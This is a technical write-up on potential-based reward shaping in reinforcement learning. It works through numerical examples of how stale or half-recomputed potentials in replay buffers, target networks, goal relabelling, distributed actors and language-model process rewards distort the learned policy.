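In the wrong-exit example, whether the agent corrects its mistake depends on whether the potential rose or fell. Suppose it rose from 0.2 to 0.5, which makes the records for cutting short outdated. The agent prefers that exit and keeps taking it, and each attempt adds a record with the current shaped reward of 0.3. If the buffer has 100 outdated records, 51 new ones bring the average reward for cutting short just below the 0.5 for finishing.

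If the potential fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the outdated records are those for finishing, and they undervalue it so much that the agent finishes only when it explores. Again, 51 new records would outweigh 100 old ones, but they take longer to collect. If the agent acts randomly 10% of the time and chooses evenly among the three actions, it finishes once in 30 choices on average and needs about 1,500 choices to collect 51 records. At 1%, it needs about 15,000. Training schedules usually reduce exploration over time, so the agent has few chances to correct an undervalued action after a revision late in training.

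### Demonstrations and offline data

An ordinary buffer eventually overwrites old records, but many systems protect some of them. The survey *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) describes methods that add demonstrations to the buffer and never overwrite them. The standard buffers in *Dynamic Experience Replay* (2020) keep all demonstrations permanently and give them top priority.

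Long-lived data remains common in robotics. In *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026), half of each training batch comes from a buffer of human corrections and the 20 fastest successful runs, where a run stays until a faster one replaces it. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) starts new trials with buffers from earlier ones and reports better performance as it retains more data. This reuse makes sense when the reward is fixed. If part of the reward came from a changing potential, the program would have to recompute the stored rewards. *PolicyIK* (2026) draws a quarter of each batch from a fixed set of demonstrations and recomputes their rewards under the reward used for training.

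Old demonstrations can keep the agent choosing the wrong exit permanently, even if they make up only a quarter of each batch. Suppose all the demonstrations finish, and their stored shaping rewards use Φ(s) = 0.5. The rest of each batch is the agent's own recent experience, with Φ(s) at 0.2. The agent finishes only once in 30 choices and otherwise cuts short. About 91% of the finish records that the learner draws are then demonstrations, so it values finishing at about 0.53 and cutting short at 0.6. Finishing would rank higher only if the agent chose it more than a sixth of the time. The demonstrations show the right action, but their old shaping makes that action look worse. If the potential had risen instead, they would have given finishing an undeserved bonus.

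In offline learning the agent trains on a fixed dataset, so the mix of shaping versions never changes. Fujimoto and colleagues explain that an online agent that overestimates an unfamiliar action will try it and correct the estimate, which an offline agent cannot do. Their experiments concern actions that are rare or missing in the data. Mixed shaping versions can mislead an offline learner even about actions with plenty of records, because a larger sample from the same mix has the same average.

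### Prioritized sampling

Some learners deliberately draw certain records more often than others. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method in which a record's priority depends on its prediction error, the gap between the target and the current estimate. New records enter with the highest priority. The learner updates a record's error only when it draws that record, so a record whose error was small when last drawn can go undrawn for a long time.

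In a deterministic environment, uneven sampling normally doesn't affect the final values in a table, because all records of an action lead to the same target. Stale shaped rewards give two records of the same action different targets, so the final value becomes an average that depends on how often each record is sampled. *Replay For Safety* (2021) deliberately uses the influence of sampling, choosing replay probabilities to obtain a safer policy.

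Schaul and colleagues reduce the bias by giving smaller updates to records that the learner draws often, but they correct it fully only at the end of training. With the starting settings for one of their variants, a record's influence on the average is proportional to its priority raised to the power 0.36, so a record with ten times the priority counts about 2.3 times as much. Suppose both exits have half their records from each version, so uniform sampling introduces no bias. If the finish records from the 0.5 version have ten times the priority of all the others, their share of the finishing average rises from 50% to 70%, and finishing's lead over cutting short shrinks from 0.2 to 0.14.

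Up-to-date priorities have a mild opposite effect. If the finish records contain rewards of both 0.5 and 0.8, a single estimate cannot match both. The rarer reward is further from the average, so its records have larger errors and the learner draws them more often. With nine old records for each new one, the settings above reduce the old version's share from 90% to about 83%. Outdated priorities reflect an earlier critic's errors, so they can raise or lower the old version's share.

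Outdated priorities are a known practical problem, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the stale-priority problem. In *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary prioritized replay consistently worsened the training of language models, which they attributed to old high-priority data dominating the samples. Multiplying each priority by a factor that shrinks as the data ages brought large improvements over training without replay. Their experiments did not involve changing potentials, but they show that old priorities can give old data too much weight in current systems. For actions with some recent records, an age factor would shift the mix of versions toward newer potentials. It could not help an action whose records are all old, because the average would still contain only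 old versions.

### The same error without a buffer

A Q-table that the agent updates after each step, without a buffer, also retains old shaping. After m updates with learning rate α, an action's estimate from before the shaping revision still has weight (1 − α)ᵐ in its current estimate. Each estimate therefore mixes old and new shaping in proportions that depend on how often the agent has tried that action since the revision.

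The original convergence proof for Q-learning makes this connection exact using an imaginary task called the action-replay process, which *Lecture Notes on Partially Known MDPs* (2021) defines in detail. When an action is taken in this task, the process goes back through the recorded attempts at that action, newest first, and replays each with a probability equal to its learning rate. If none is replayed, the task ends with the action's initial Q-value as the reward. The optimal values of this task equal the values in the online table.

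Suppose a table of action values has settled at 0.8 for finishing, 0.7 for waiting and 0.6 for cutting short, with Φ(s) at 0.2. The potential then rises to 0.5, so the correct values become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. An agent that always picks the highest value, with a learning rate of 0.1, keeps finishing at first, which lowers only the value of finishing. After four attempts that value is 0.697, just below the 0.7 for waiting. The agent then switches back and forth between finishing and waiting until both values are below 0.6, and it cuts short on its 21st choice after the revision. Further attempts also lower the values of waiting and cutting short, and finishing has the highest value again. If the potential falls instead, each attempt at finishing raises its value, so this agent never switches away from the right action.

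When a value table is updated online, the effect of old shaping rewards fades as the agent retries each action. A learner with a replay buffer keeps sampling the old rewards, so more training on the same records only moves its value estimates closer to the biased average of those rewards.

Behboudian and colleagues saw a related effect, also in tabular learning without a replay buffer, where learning was slow even with good advice. Advice that is always positive makes their learned potential steadily more negative, so adding back the latest potential penalises the actions the adviser recommended.

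## What happens when only one of the two potential terms is recomputed?

A program can avoid stale shaped rewards by recomputing the shaping terms of old records after each revision of Φ. Each shaping term depends on two potentials, Φ(s) and Φ(s′), and refreshing only one can be worse than refreshing neither. When both are old, each record still contains a valid shaping term, and the learned policy stays correct as long as all actions have the same mix of versions. When only one is recomputed, the policy can change even if every record contains the same pair of versions.

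### The error in each direction

Bahrpeyma describes one direction of this fault in words, but the literature does not derive the size of the error in either direction, so a derivation follows.

Suppose an actor wrote all the records under Φ_old, and training has since revised the potential to Φ_new. The revision at each state is Δ(s) = Φ_new(s) − Φ_old(s). If the learner refreshes only the arrival term, the shaping term becomes

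γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s) = [γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_new(s)] + Δ(s).

The bracket is correct shaping under the new potential. The remainder is a bonus of Δ(s) for every step the agent takes from s. If the learner refreshes only the departure term, the result is

γΦ_old(s′) − Φ_new(s) = [γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_new(s)] − γΔ(s′),

which is correct shaping minus a charge of γΔ(s′) for every step into s′. A step that ends the episode carries no such charge, because the potential at the end is zero under both versions.

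The learner finds the best policy for a task with reward r + Δ(s), which may differ from the best policy for the original task. Although the bonus Δ(s) is the same for every action in s, the agent's actions determine which states it visits afterwards and how many, and it collects a bonus in each of them.

On a path of T steps from s₀ to the end of an episode, refreshing only the arrival terms adds

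Δ(s₀) + γΔ(s₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹Δ(s_{T−1})

to the correct shaped return. Refreshing only the departure terms subtracts the same sum without Δ(s₀). Every path from s₀ shares Δ(s₀), so in their effect on the ranking of paths the two errors are exact opposites. A rise in the potential under one has the same effect as an equal fall under the other. If the arrival terms contain a larger number for a state than the departure terms do, the agent gains by passing through that state. If they contain a smaller number, it loses.

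### Why the 2012 theorem does not help

A record with an old departure term and a fresh arrival term has the same form as the shaping term in Devlin and Kudenko's theorem, γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t), where the arrival term also uses the newer potential. Under the theorem, the next transition subtracts the same newer potential for s′ that was used on arrival, but with one-term recomputation, the record of leaving s′ still subtracts the older one.

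In the one-state example, suppose the potential of s rises from 0.2 to 0.4 while the agent waits, and then stays there. With γ = 0.9, the theorem's pairing gives this first wait a shaping term of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16. The agent then receives 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.04 for a second wait and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for finishing. The discounted total is 0.61, which correctly equals the task return of 0.81 minus the starting potential of 0.2. If the learner instead recomputes only the arrival terms of old records, the agent receives 0.16 for each wait and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for finishing. The total rises to about 0.95 because the agent can collect the gain from a single revision each time it waits.

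Bahrpeyma considers a stored transition that keeps its original departure term but takes its arrival term from a later training epoch, and writes that "no version of the dynamic argument applies to it". The later potential may also reflect data that did not exist when the agent arrived, but the theorem requires each potential to be known at the time of the decision. Bahrpeyma does not discuss the opposite mismatch, a fresh departure term with an old arrival term, but the general identity for mixed versions rules it out in the same way.

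### A rise in the potential becomes a payment for staying alive

Suppose a revision raises the potential of every state by the same amount c, except at the end of an episode, where it stays at zero. If the learner recomputes both terms, every action's value falls by c and the best policy stays the same. Bahrpeyma cautions that such a shift in an episodic task alters the incentive to end the episode. The shift does change the immediate rewards, but an agent that delays the end of the episode still has the higher potential subtracted from its reward when the episode ends.

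If the learner refreshes only the arrival terms, the agent receives c for every step it takes. An episode of T steps collects

c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

which grows with the length of the episode, so the agent gains by not finishing.

If the current state's potential is a stale 0.2 and the next state's is recomputed as 0.4, waiting earns 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.16 a step. Waiting forever is then worth 0.16 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.6, while finishing at once is worth 0.8, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing in the original task. Recomputing both potentials gives −0.4 for waiting forever and 0.6 for finishing at once. In this example, the agent prefers to wait whenever the potential rises by more than 1/9, from 0.2 to above about 0.31.

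A learned potential rarely changes by the same amount in every state. It may rise most in states that the agent has recently found to lie on the way to the goal, and the bonus is then largest there. The agent can gain reward by moving back and forth between two such states without going on to the goal, much like the bicycle that rode in circles. Bahrpeyma notes that under correct shaping, single steps around a loop may give positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its shaped return by looping. That guarantee no longer holds when only one term is recomputed.

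Experiments in imitation learning, where an agent learns from examples of expert behaviour, show that agents respond to such rewards. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested a method that rewards an agent for behaviour that a classifier cannot tell from the expert's. When the rewards were always positive, the agent failed to learn the task in any environment, and its episodes always ran to the time limit. When the rewards were always negative, episodes in environments with several ways to end were shorter, but the agent succeeded less often. These experiments did not involve potentials, but they show that the sign of a reward given at every step can be enough to determine whether an agent finishes.

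### The mirror case rewards ending early

Refreshing only the departure terms after a rise has the opposite effect. It can change the policy only if the task has a longer route that is worth taking. Suppose the agent can finish immediately from s for a reward of 1, or "prepare", which gives no reward but leads to a second state where finishing gives 1.2. Preparing is the better choice because its value is 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08. The potential of both states rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

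If both terms are recomputed, preparing earns 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.4 = −0.04 and finishing from the second state earns 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8. The total is −0.04 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.68, against 0.60 for finishing at once. If the arrival term is not recomputed, preparing earns 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.22, and the total falls to 0.50. Finishing at once still earns 0.60, so the agent does that and gets the smaller task reward.

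The table compares both tasks under each kind of recomputation.

| Task and plan | Both terms fresh | Fresh arrival, old departure | Old arrival, fresh departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state: finish at once | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| One state: wait once, then finish | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| One state: wait forever | −0.40 | 1.60 | −2.20 |
| Two states: finish at once | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Two states: prepare, then finish | 0.68 | 1.06 | 0.50 |

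Each error produces the wrong policy on one task but keeps the right policy on the other and widens the right action's lead there. Refreshing only the arrival terms raises the lead of preparing from 0.08 to 0.26, and refreshing only the departure terms raises the lead of finishing at once over waiting once from 0.10 to 0.28. A faulty program may therefore learn faster than a correct one on a task where its error favours the right action.

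*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning and imitation learning, includes two tasks that test for the same problem. In both, the agent can alternate between two states until time runs out or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes early does well in the negative task and badly in the positive one, and an algorithm with the opposite bias does the reverse. Testing on only one task could therefore make a biased algorithm look good.

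### A cached departure potential beside a live arrival potential

A program that follows the 2012 theorem can store the potential it computes on arriving at a state and reuse it on leaving. This halves the number of evaluations, which matters if the potential comes from a large vision model. OmniGibson's *potential_reward*, a reward function in a robot simulator, works in a similar way. It computes a potential at the start of each episode, then gives a reward proportional to the change in potential between time steps.

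The cached value becomes a problem when it is stored in the replay buffer. Suppose each record contains the state, the next state and the cached Φ(s), and the learner applies the current potential function to the next state whenever it draws the record. The arrival term is then always up to date, but the departure term dates from when the actor wrote the record, so the step receives a bonus equal to the whole rise in Φ(s) since then. Small revisions add up. If the potential rises by 0.001 with each revision and the average record in a batch is 200 revisions old, the average bonus is 0.2, the same as in the example of endless waiting.

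If the potential stops changing, new records contain matching values and gradually correct the error. In the one-state example, an agent that waits adds records with the correct shaping term of −0.04. If the buffer holds 100 old waiting records with a term of 0.16, 67 new ones bring the value of waiting below 0.8, the value of finishing. The opposite error takes longer to correct, because the agent needs 126 new records of preparing to outweigh 100 old ones, and it prepares only when it explores.

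It is hard to tell from published descriptions whether a system has this fault. Bahrpeyma objects that Müller and Kudenko's description does not make clear whether they refresh one term of each stored transition or both, and treats their claim of policy invariance as an open question. However, Müller and Kudenko's formula uses a single Φ for both terms, and their records contain no potentials that could go out of date, which suggests that they recompute both.

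### A target network for one term and the current network for the other

Mixed versions can also arise without stored potentials. Many learners keep two copies of their value network. The current network changes at every update, while the target network lags behind it and supplies the values of next states, which helps keep training stable. The program updates the target network either by copying the current network at intervals or by gradually averaging in the current parameters.

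If the potential is the agent's own value estimate, the target and current networks give two versions of it. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, the potential of a state is its highest Q-value multiplied by a constant η. A standard learner has already run the target network on s′ to compute the target, and the current network on s to compute the prediction error. Reusing both results would save computation but pair an old arrival term with a fresh departure term. While value estimates are rising, this mix adds a penalty to every step that doesn't end the episode, which favours ending early. Using the current network for s′ and the target network for s would instead add a bonus to each step.

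The paper's convergence proof takes both terms from the same value estimate. In its experiments, computing the potential with the current network worked drastically better than using the target network, although the researchers had expected the slower target network to provide a more stable potential. They compared the two networks but did not report results for a mixture. Following this finding means running the current network on s′ as well as on s. Switching only the term for s would create the fault, because the two terms would then come from different networks.

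Even a small gap between the networks can add up, because it applies at every step. In the paper's Atari experiments, the program copied the network every 1,000 steps, γ was 0.99, and an η of about 2 gave the best overall results. Suppose that value estimates rise steadily by 0.01 between copies. The average gap between the networks is then 0.005, and η doubles it to 0.01. If the arrival term came from the current network and the departure term from the target network, the agent would receive an extra 0.01 per step on average. Over an endless episode, the discounted sum of this extra reward is 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1, equal to the largest task reward the agent could get in a single step of those experiments.

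This error disappears if the value estimates settle, because the two networks then agree. Until then, it affects new records as much as old ones, so collecting more data does not reduce it.

### Goal relabelling

Some agents learn to reach many different goals, and their networks take the current goal as an input along with the state. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way for them to learn from failed attempts. If a robot tries to push a box to one place and the box ends up somewhere else, the program stores the episode a second time as if the box's final position had been the goal, and recomputes the rewards. In a test where the agent had to flip bits to match a target pattern, ordinary Q-learning with a neural network solved the task with at most 13 bits, while the same method with this relabelling solved it with up to 50.

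A potential for such an agent usually depends on the goal. *D-Shape* (2022), which combines goal relabelling with reward shaping, uses the negative distance between the state and the goal as its potential. It treats the goal as part of the state so that the 1999 theorem applies. Changing the goal then changes the potential of both s and s′, even if the potential function stays the same. The difference Φ(s,g′) − Φ(s,g), where g is the original goal and g′ the new one, replaces Δ(s).

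Suppose an agent on a numbered line moves from 3 to 4 with its goal at 10, and the program later changes the goal to 5. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 0.9, the correct new shaping reward is 0.9 × (−1) − (−2) = 1.1. If the program recomputes only the arrival potential, the reward is 0.9 × (−1) − (−7) = 6.1. With the same error, a step away from the goal, from 3 to 2, earns 4.3 when it should earn −0.7. Both rewards are 5 too high because position 3 is 5 units closer to the new goal than to the old one. If the program recomputes only the departure potential, the step to 4 earns −3.4.

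These errors are unlikely to average out. Relabelling usually picks a goal that the agent reached later in the same episode, which tends to be closer than the original goal, so the potential is usually higher under the new goal. Using the old goal in the departure term then favours long episodes, and using it in the arrival term favours short ones. The error is present from the first batch and can be much larger than the effect of a gradual revision.

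The original algorithm writes the new goal into both states before storing the transition. A widely used implementation, Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.her.her_replay_buffer*, does the same when it draws a batch; according to a comment in the code, both observations must have the same goal. But the code passes the reward function only the position reached, the new goal and an optional dictionary of extra information. It does not pass the position the agent left, so a designer adding a shaping term has to get the departure potential from somewhere else.

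The dictionary is the obvious place to store information about the departure state. The Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API*, which defines this interface for a set of robot environments, reserves the dictionary for information that does not depend on the goal. A departure position meets this rule because the function can compute its potential with the new goal, but a departure potential breaks it because it was computed with the old one. The documentation also gives a consistency check, in which the environment's reward must equal the function's reward for the same transition. A faulty reward function that uses the cached potential would pass this check, because the check uses the original goal, for which that potential is correct.

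Other shortcuts fail too. Stable-Baselines3 does not save the dictionary by default, so a function that reads the departure potential from it may find nothing. If the function substitutes zero, the departure term disappears and the agent is penalized at every step for its distance from the goal. A reward function might instead keep the last potential in a variable. But Stable-Baselines3 computes rewards for a whole relabelled batch by calling the first running environment's reward function, so the variable would hold the potential of wherever that environment's agent happened to be.

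Using the same goal in both terms does not guarantee that shaping will help. Andrychowicz and colleagues replaced the success-or-failure reward in three robot-arm tasks with distance-based rewards, some of which compared the distance to the same goal before and after each step. The agents failed at all three tasks, with or without relabelling. The researchers suggested that these rewards differed too much from the actual measure of success, and that penalties for moving a box the wrong way taught some agents not to touch it. Poor results from shaping with relabelled goals therefore do not by themselves show that the goals were mismatched.

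## What happens when actors and learners hold different versions of the potential?

Cached potentials, target networks and relabelled goals can mix versions of the potential within a single program. Separate actors and learners also mix versions, because each process has its own copy and the copies change at different times.

### How one transition travels

The timings of a real system show how far apart the copies can get. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) describes Ape-X, which learned Atari games with 360 actors and one learner. Its rewards came from the games. If a designer added a learned potential, the learner would keep revising it while the actors used their own copies to compute shaping terms.

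Each Ape-X actor copied the learner's network about every 2.8 seconds, or every 100 of its own transitions. The learner made about 19 updates a second, so an actor was more than 50 updates behind by the time it fetched the next copy. Each actor held its transitions until it had a batch, then sent them to a shared buffer that held about two million. Together, the actors added about 12,500 transitions a second, so the oldest in the buffer were about 160 seconds, or 3,000 updates, old. The learner also fetched up to 16 batches in advance, which could add most of another second of delay.

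These delays did little harm when the game rewards were fixed. Larger buffers, which keep records for longer, even helped slightly. When the potential changes, different versions of it could mix at four points on the route.

| Point on the route | What can differ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An actor receives new weights during an episode | The potential added on entering a state and the one subtracted on leaving it | An error in the episode's return |
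| Actors refresh their copies at different times | The versions behind rewards for different actions in one state | A biased comparison between those actions |
| A record waits in a queue or buffer | The version in the record and the learner's current version | A stale shaped reward |
| The learner draws the record | The two terms, if the learner refreshes only one | A bonus or charge at every step |

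Ordinary replay buffers already have the problems in the last two rows. The first two need a closer look.

### New weights in the middle of an episode

Suppose new weights arrive while the agent is in state s_t, and the actor computes both terms afresh at each step. The potentials match at every other state along the way, so the general identity for mixed versions leaves a single term, and the return gains

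γᵗ[Φ_old(s_t) − Φ_new(s_t)].

If the potential of s_t rises by 0.2 at step 10 and γ = 0.9, the return from the start changes by 0.9¹⁰ × (−0.2), or about −0.07. This change is small only because it is discounted over ten steps. The return from one step before the update changes by 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.18.

That is enough to change a decision in the one-state example, where finishing immediately beats waiting by 0.1. If the potential falls by 0.2 during a wait, the agent gains 0.18, and waiting once looks 0.08 better than finishing. But an agent can't foresee an update, and its learned values average over visits with and without one. If an actor refreshes its copy every 100 steps, only about one visit in 100 coincides with an update.

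Refreshing less often doesn't help, because each jump is larger. Suppose a potential rises by 0.001 for every step the actor takes. Refreshing every 10 steps produces jumps of 0.01, and every 100 steps, jumps of 0.1. Either way, the average penalty is 0.001 per step, which gives a discounted total of about 0.1 over an endless episode with γ = 0.99. This penalty favours ending the episode early, while a steadily falling potential favours prolonging it.

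The actor can remove the residue by storing the potential it computes on arriving at s_t and subtracting that value when it leaves, as in Devlin and Kudenko's theorem. It must compute the whole shaping term itself, because having the learner compute the arrival term would bring back the one-term error.

An actor could also accept new potentials only between episodes. In Ape-X, though, an episode could last up to 50,000 frames, or about six minutes at the actors' usual speed. An actor that waited for the episode to end would skip up to 125 refreshes.

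### Multi-step returns and one-step updates

Many learners add up several rewards before they turn to the critic. An n-step return is the discounted sum of the next n rewards plus the critic's estimate for the state reached after them. If new weights arrive k steps into this window, with k between 1 and n − 1, and the actor computes both terms afresh at each step, the shaping terms in the window add up to

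γⁿΦ_new(s_{t+n}) − Φ_old(s_t) − γᵏΔ(s_{t+k}),

where Δ is the revision. The last term is the mid-episode residue.

Ape-X used three-step returns on Atari. A three-step window has two intermediate states, so with a refresh every 100 transitions, about 2% of the returns would contain a residue. The learner would be unable to remove it, because Ape-X's actors summed the three rewards before sending them and kept only the first and last states of the window. The record would therefore not include the state where the refresh happened.

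A λ-return averages n-step returns of every length, giving length n the weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. Only returns longer than k steps contain the residue, and their weights add up to λᵏ, so the λ-return contains the term −(γλ)ᵏΔ(s_{t+k}). For a rise of 0.2 ten steps ahead, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.95, this term is about −0.04, compared with −0.07 in the full return. Lowering λ shrinks the residue but makes the learner rely more on its critic, whose estimates may reflect still other versions of the potential.

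At λ = 0 the learner makes one-step updates, so each target contains a single shaping term and no residue, but the average error remains. Suppose an actor visits s 100 times, and on one visit the potential of s rises by 0.2 between arrival and departure. The 100 departure terms then include the new potential one more time than the 100 arrival terms do, so their averages differ by 0.002. The critic learns its value for s from the departure terms, which makes entering s look slightly worse than it should. A multi-step learner receives the same error as a loss of 0.2 on one visit in 100.

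Caching removes this difference because the arrival and departure on each visit to s then use the same version of the potential. One-step learning also requires the rewards for different actions in s to come from the same mix of versions, which caching does not ensure.

The systems also differ in where the mismatch occurs. In *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer et al., 2018), each actor fetches new weights before every n-step trajectory and sends the complete trajectory to the learner. Shaping terms within a trajectory would all use one version of the potential and cancel correctly. The learner then adds its critic's estimate for the last state, and this estimate reflects whatever versions the critic has learned from. The mismatch would therefore occur at the boundaries between trajectories.

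### Why importance weights do not update a reward

IMPALA has a correction for outdated actors, called V-trace. While a trajectory waits in the queue, the learner's policy π moves ahead of the policy μ that the actor used. V-trace multiplies each prediction error by a ratio of the two policies' action probabilities:

ρ_t [r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)], with ρ_t = min(ρ̄, π(a_t|s_t) / μ(a_t|s_t)).

If the actor chose an action with probability 0.5 and the learner's policy would now choose it with probability 0.25, the error is weighted by 0.5. The cap ρ̄ limits the weight of any single step. A second set of capped ratios controls how far later errors affect earlier states.

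The V-trace correction matters a great deal when the policy is out of date. Espeholt and colleagues tested it on five tasks in a 3D environment, with half of each batch from a replay buffer, and it did best on four. On one exploration task it scored 250.8, against 85.0 with no correction.

None of V-trace's importance ratios depends on the reward, and the formula uses r_t exactly as the actor sent it. If the actor and learner have identical policies and the caps are 1 or more, every ratio is 1 and the V-trace target reduces to the ordinary n-step return, including any residue from a revised potential. The convergence theorem for V-trace assumes a single reward function over states and actions. If the stored rewards come from several versions of the potential, the same argument holds with their weighted average as the reward, so V-trace correctly evaluates a policy for that averaged reward,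 which defines the wrong task.

The ratios can still help indirectly, which the literature on V-trace does not discuss because it assumes a fixed reward. In the one-state example with two exits, finishing earns 1 and cutting short earns 0.8. Suppose the buffer holds 100 choices from when Φ(s) was 0.5 and 100 from when it was 0.2. The earlier policy finished 90% of the time, and the later policy finished 10% of the time.

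| Weighting of the records | Average reward for finishing | Average reward for cutting short |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Full ratios | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Ratios capped at 1, learner uses the later policy | 0.65 | 0.57 |

Without importance weights, cutting short wrongly looks better. Full importance ratios cancel the difference between the two policies, so both versions of the potential count equally for both exits, which restores the true lead of 0.2 over cutting short. Capping the ratios at 1, which worked best in IMPALA's tests, gives the right order but a lead of only 0.08.

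This repair works only if the agent tried each action under each version. If all the finish records come from one version, weighting cannot supply the missing ones. The ratios also do not remove the mid-episode residue, and they cannot correct a mismatch between the potential added on entering a state and the potentials in the critic's value for that state. Ape-X used multi-step returns without these ratios, so it would not get even the indirect benefit.

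### Actors that explore at different rates

Ape-X gave each actor its own fixed exploration rate, from 0.4 down to about 0.0007. Roughly four fifths of the actors acted randomly less than 10% of the time. These differences affect shaping if an actor's exploration rate is related to the age of its potential, because the version of the potential in a record then depends on the action.

In Ape-X, all actors refreshed at the same interval, so any such link would probably be weak. It could arise if the exploring actors ran on slower machines or if actors accepted new potentials only between episodes. In the second case, cautious actors would hold older copies because they tend to survive longer in many games.

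Suppose four actors almost never explore and a fifth acts randomly 40% of the time. The potential of s has risen from 0.2 to 0.5. The four have the new version, the fifth still has the old one, and all five prefer to finish. After each actor has made 300 choices, the buffer contains 1,200 finish records from the new version and about 220 from the old. The 40 or so records of cutting short all come from the old version. The average stored reward is about 0.55 for finishing and 0.6 for cutting short, so the learner switches to the wrong exit. The four actors soon follow, and their new records lower the value of cutting short to 0.3 plus whatever the old records add. The preference can swing back and forth for as long as the versions differ.

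The opposite lag is worse. Suppose the four actors have the old version, the exploring actor has the new one, and the learner already prefers cutting short. The four keep adding records of cutting short with a reward of 0.6, while the exploring actor's rare records of finishing have a reward of only 0.5. Cutting short averages about 0.55, so the learner still prefers it. More data from the same actors doesn't help, because their copies still differ in age and the mix of rewards stays the same.

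### Where distributed agents have computed learned rewards

Ape-X and IMPALA trained on the environment's own rewards. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann et al., 2020) added a learned novelty bonus to a similar system with 256 actors. Each actor computed the bonus, multiplied it by a fixed weight β, added it to the game reward and stored the sum. The learner trained on these sums and used the same batches to update the two networks behind the bonus. One network compares situations within an episode, and the other estimates how unfamiliar a state is across all of training. The bonuses in the buffer therefore came from older versions of networks that the learner was still changing.

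The actor adds this bonus for reaching an unfamiliar situation and subtracts nothing on leaving, so it is not a potential difference and would not cancel even if every version were current. According to Bahrpeyma, bonuses from learned world models in general lack exact policy invariance unless the designer turns them into a valid time-indexed potential.

The system did well despite the outdated bonuses. It averaged 8,400 points in the game *Pitfall!*, and was the first to score above zero there without demonstrations or hand-made features. This is some evidence that a large learner can tolerate an old novelty bonus, but we can infer little from it about potentials, where a small error can accumulate at every step and the designer expects the optimal policy to stay the same.

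Two details of the design would be useful for shaping. The actors stored the bonus separately as well as in the summed reward, so a program could recover the task reward. The value network also took β as an input, which let it learn separate values for 32 weightings of the bonus. It had no input for the version of the bonus networks, but it received the previous bonus, because a reward that varies in ways the agent cannot predict from states and actions can turn the task into one with hidden information.

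### Language models with a process reward

Language-model training now uses dense rewards that change during training as well. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced PRIME, a method they tested on mathematics and coding problems. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each token (a word or part of one) is an action. A program checks the final answer, and a second language model, the process reward model, supplies a reward for every token:

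r(y_t) = β log[π_φ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t)].

Here y_<t is the text before token y_t, π_φ is the process reward model, π_ref is a reference model, and β is a scaling constant set to 0.05. The log-ratio form comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which showed that a model trained only on judgements of whole answers can also score the steps within them.

PRIME retrains the process reward model on every batch. In Cui and colleagues' comparison, a frozen reward model became less accurate as the policy changed, while retrained ones became more accurate.

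PRIME's token rewards resemble potential differences but do not guarantee policy invariance. Let Φ be the running total of token rewards for the text so far. With γ = 1, each token's reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). But the total at the end of a response is not zero and differs between responses, so it acts as an extra reward for producing particular responses. PRIME therefore lacks policy invariance even when actors and learners hold the same version, though mixed versions could still distort its training signal.

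In PRIME's default loop, the policy generates a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, the program updates the reward model, and the policy then trains on the scores from before that update. Cui and colleagues compared this with scoring the batch again after the update. The second scoring was more accurate, but the policy earned similar rewards during training either way. This suggests that a lag of one update does little harm when it is the same for every response. The comparison did not test a mixture of reward model versions, because all the scores in a batch came from one version. The published loop also runs these stages in turn, so no separate actors generate text while the learner trains.

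The effects of an asynchronous version have to be worked out from the formulas. Suppose the system scored tokens as it generated them, and a new reward model arrived partway through a response. The response's total would be

Φ_new(whole response) − Δ(text before the update),

which is the mid-episode residue again, with no discount to shrink it. PRIME avoids this by scoring each finished response in a single pass.

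Different responses to the same prompt could still have scores from different versions. PRIME generates four responses per prompt and compares each one's score with the average of the other three. Suppose four responses are equally good, but one was scored by a version that gives 0.1 more. That response gets an advantage of 0.1 and the others get about −0.03 each, so the policy learns to favour it only because of when it was scored. PRIME's policy update includes a capped ratio of new to old token probabilities. Like the ratios in V-trace, this ratio adjusts for changes in the policy but does not change the score.

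One variant of PRIME replaces the fixed reference model with the policy's own recent probabilities, and it had similar rewards in training. In an asynchronous system, however, both the numerator and denominator of the log-ratio would change over time, so two scores could differ because either model had changed.

*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses potentials more directly, for language-model agents that act over many turns in text-based household tasks and a simulated online shop. The agent attempts the same task several times. The potential of a situation is the average return from all visits to it across these attempts, and the method scores an action by the potential of the next situation minus that of the current one. An action in a failed attempt, such as opening the right cabinet, can therefore earn credit if other attempts succeeded from the situation it led to.

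As Zheng and colleagues say, this is not reward shaping in the 1999 sense either. They standardise each difference against those of other actions from the same situation, then add the result to that action's advantage instead of to the reward. The differences are never summed along a path, so they don't telescope.

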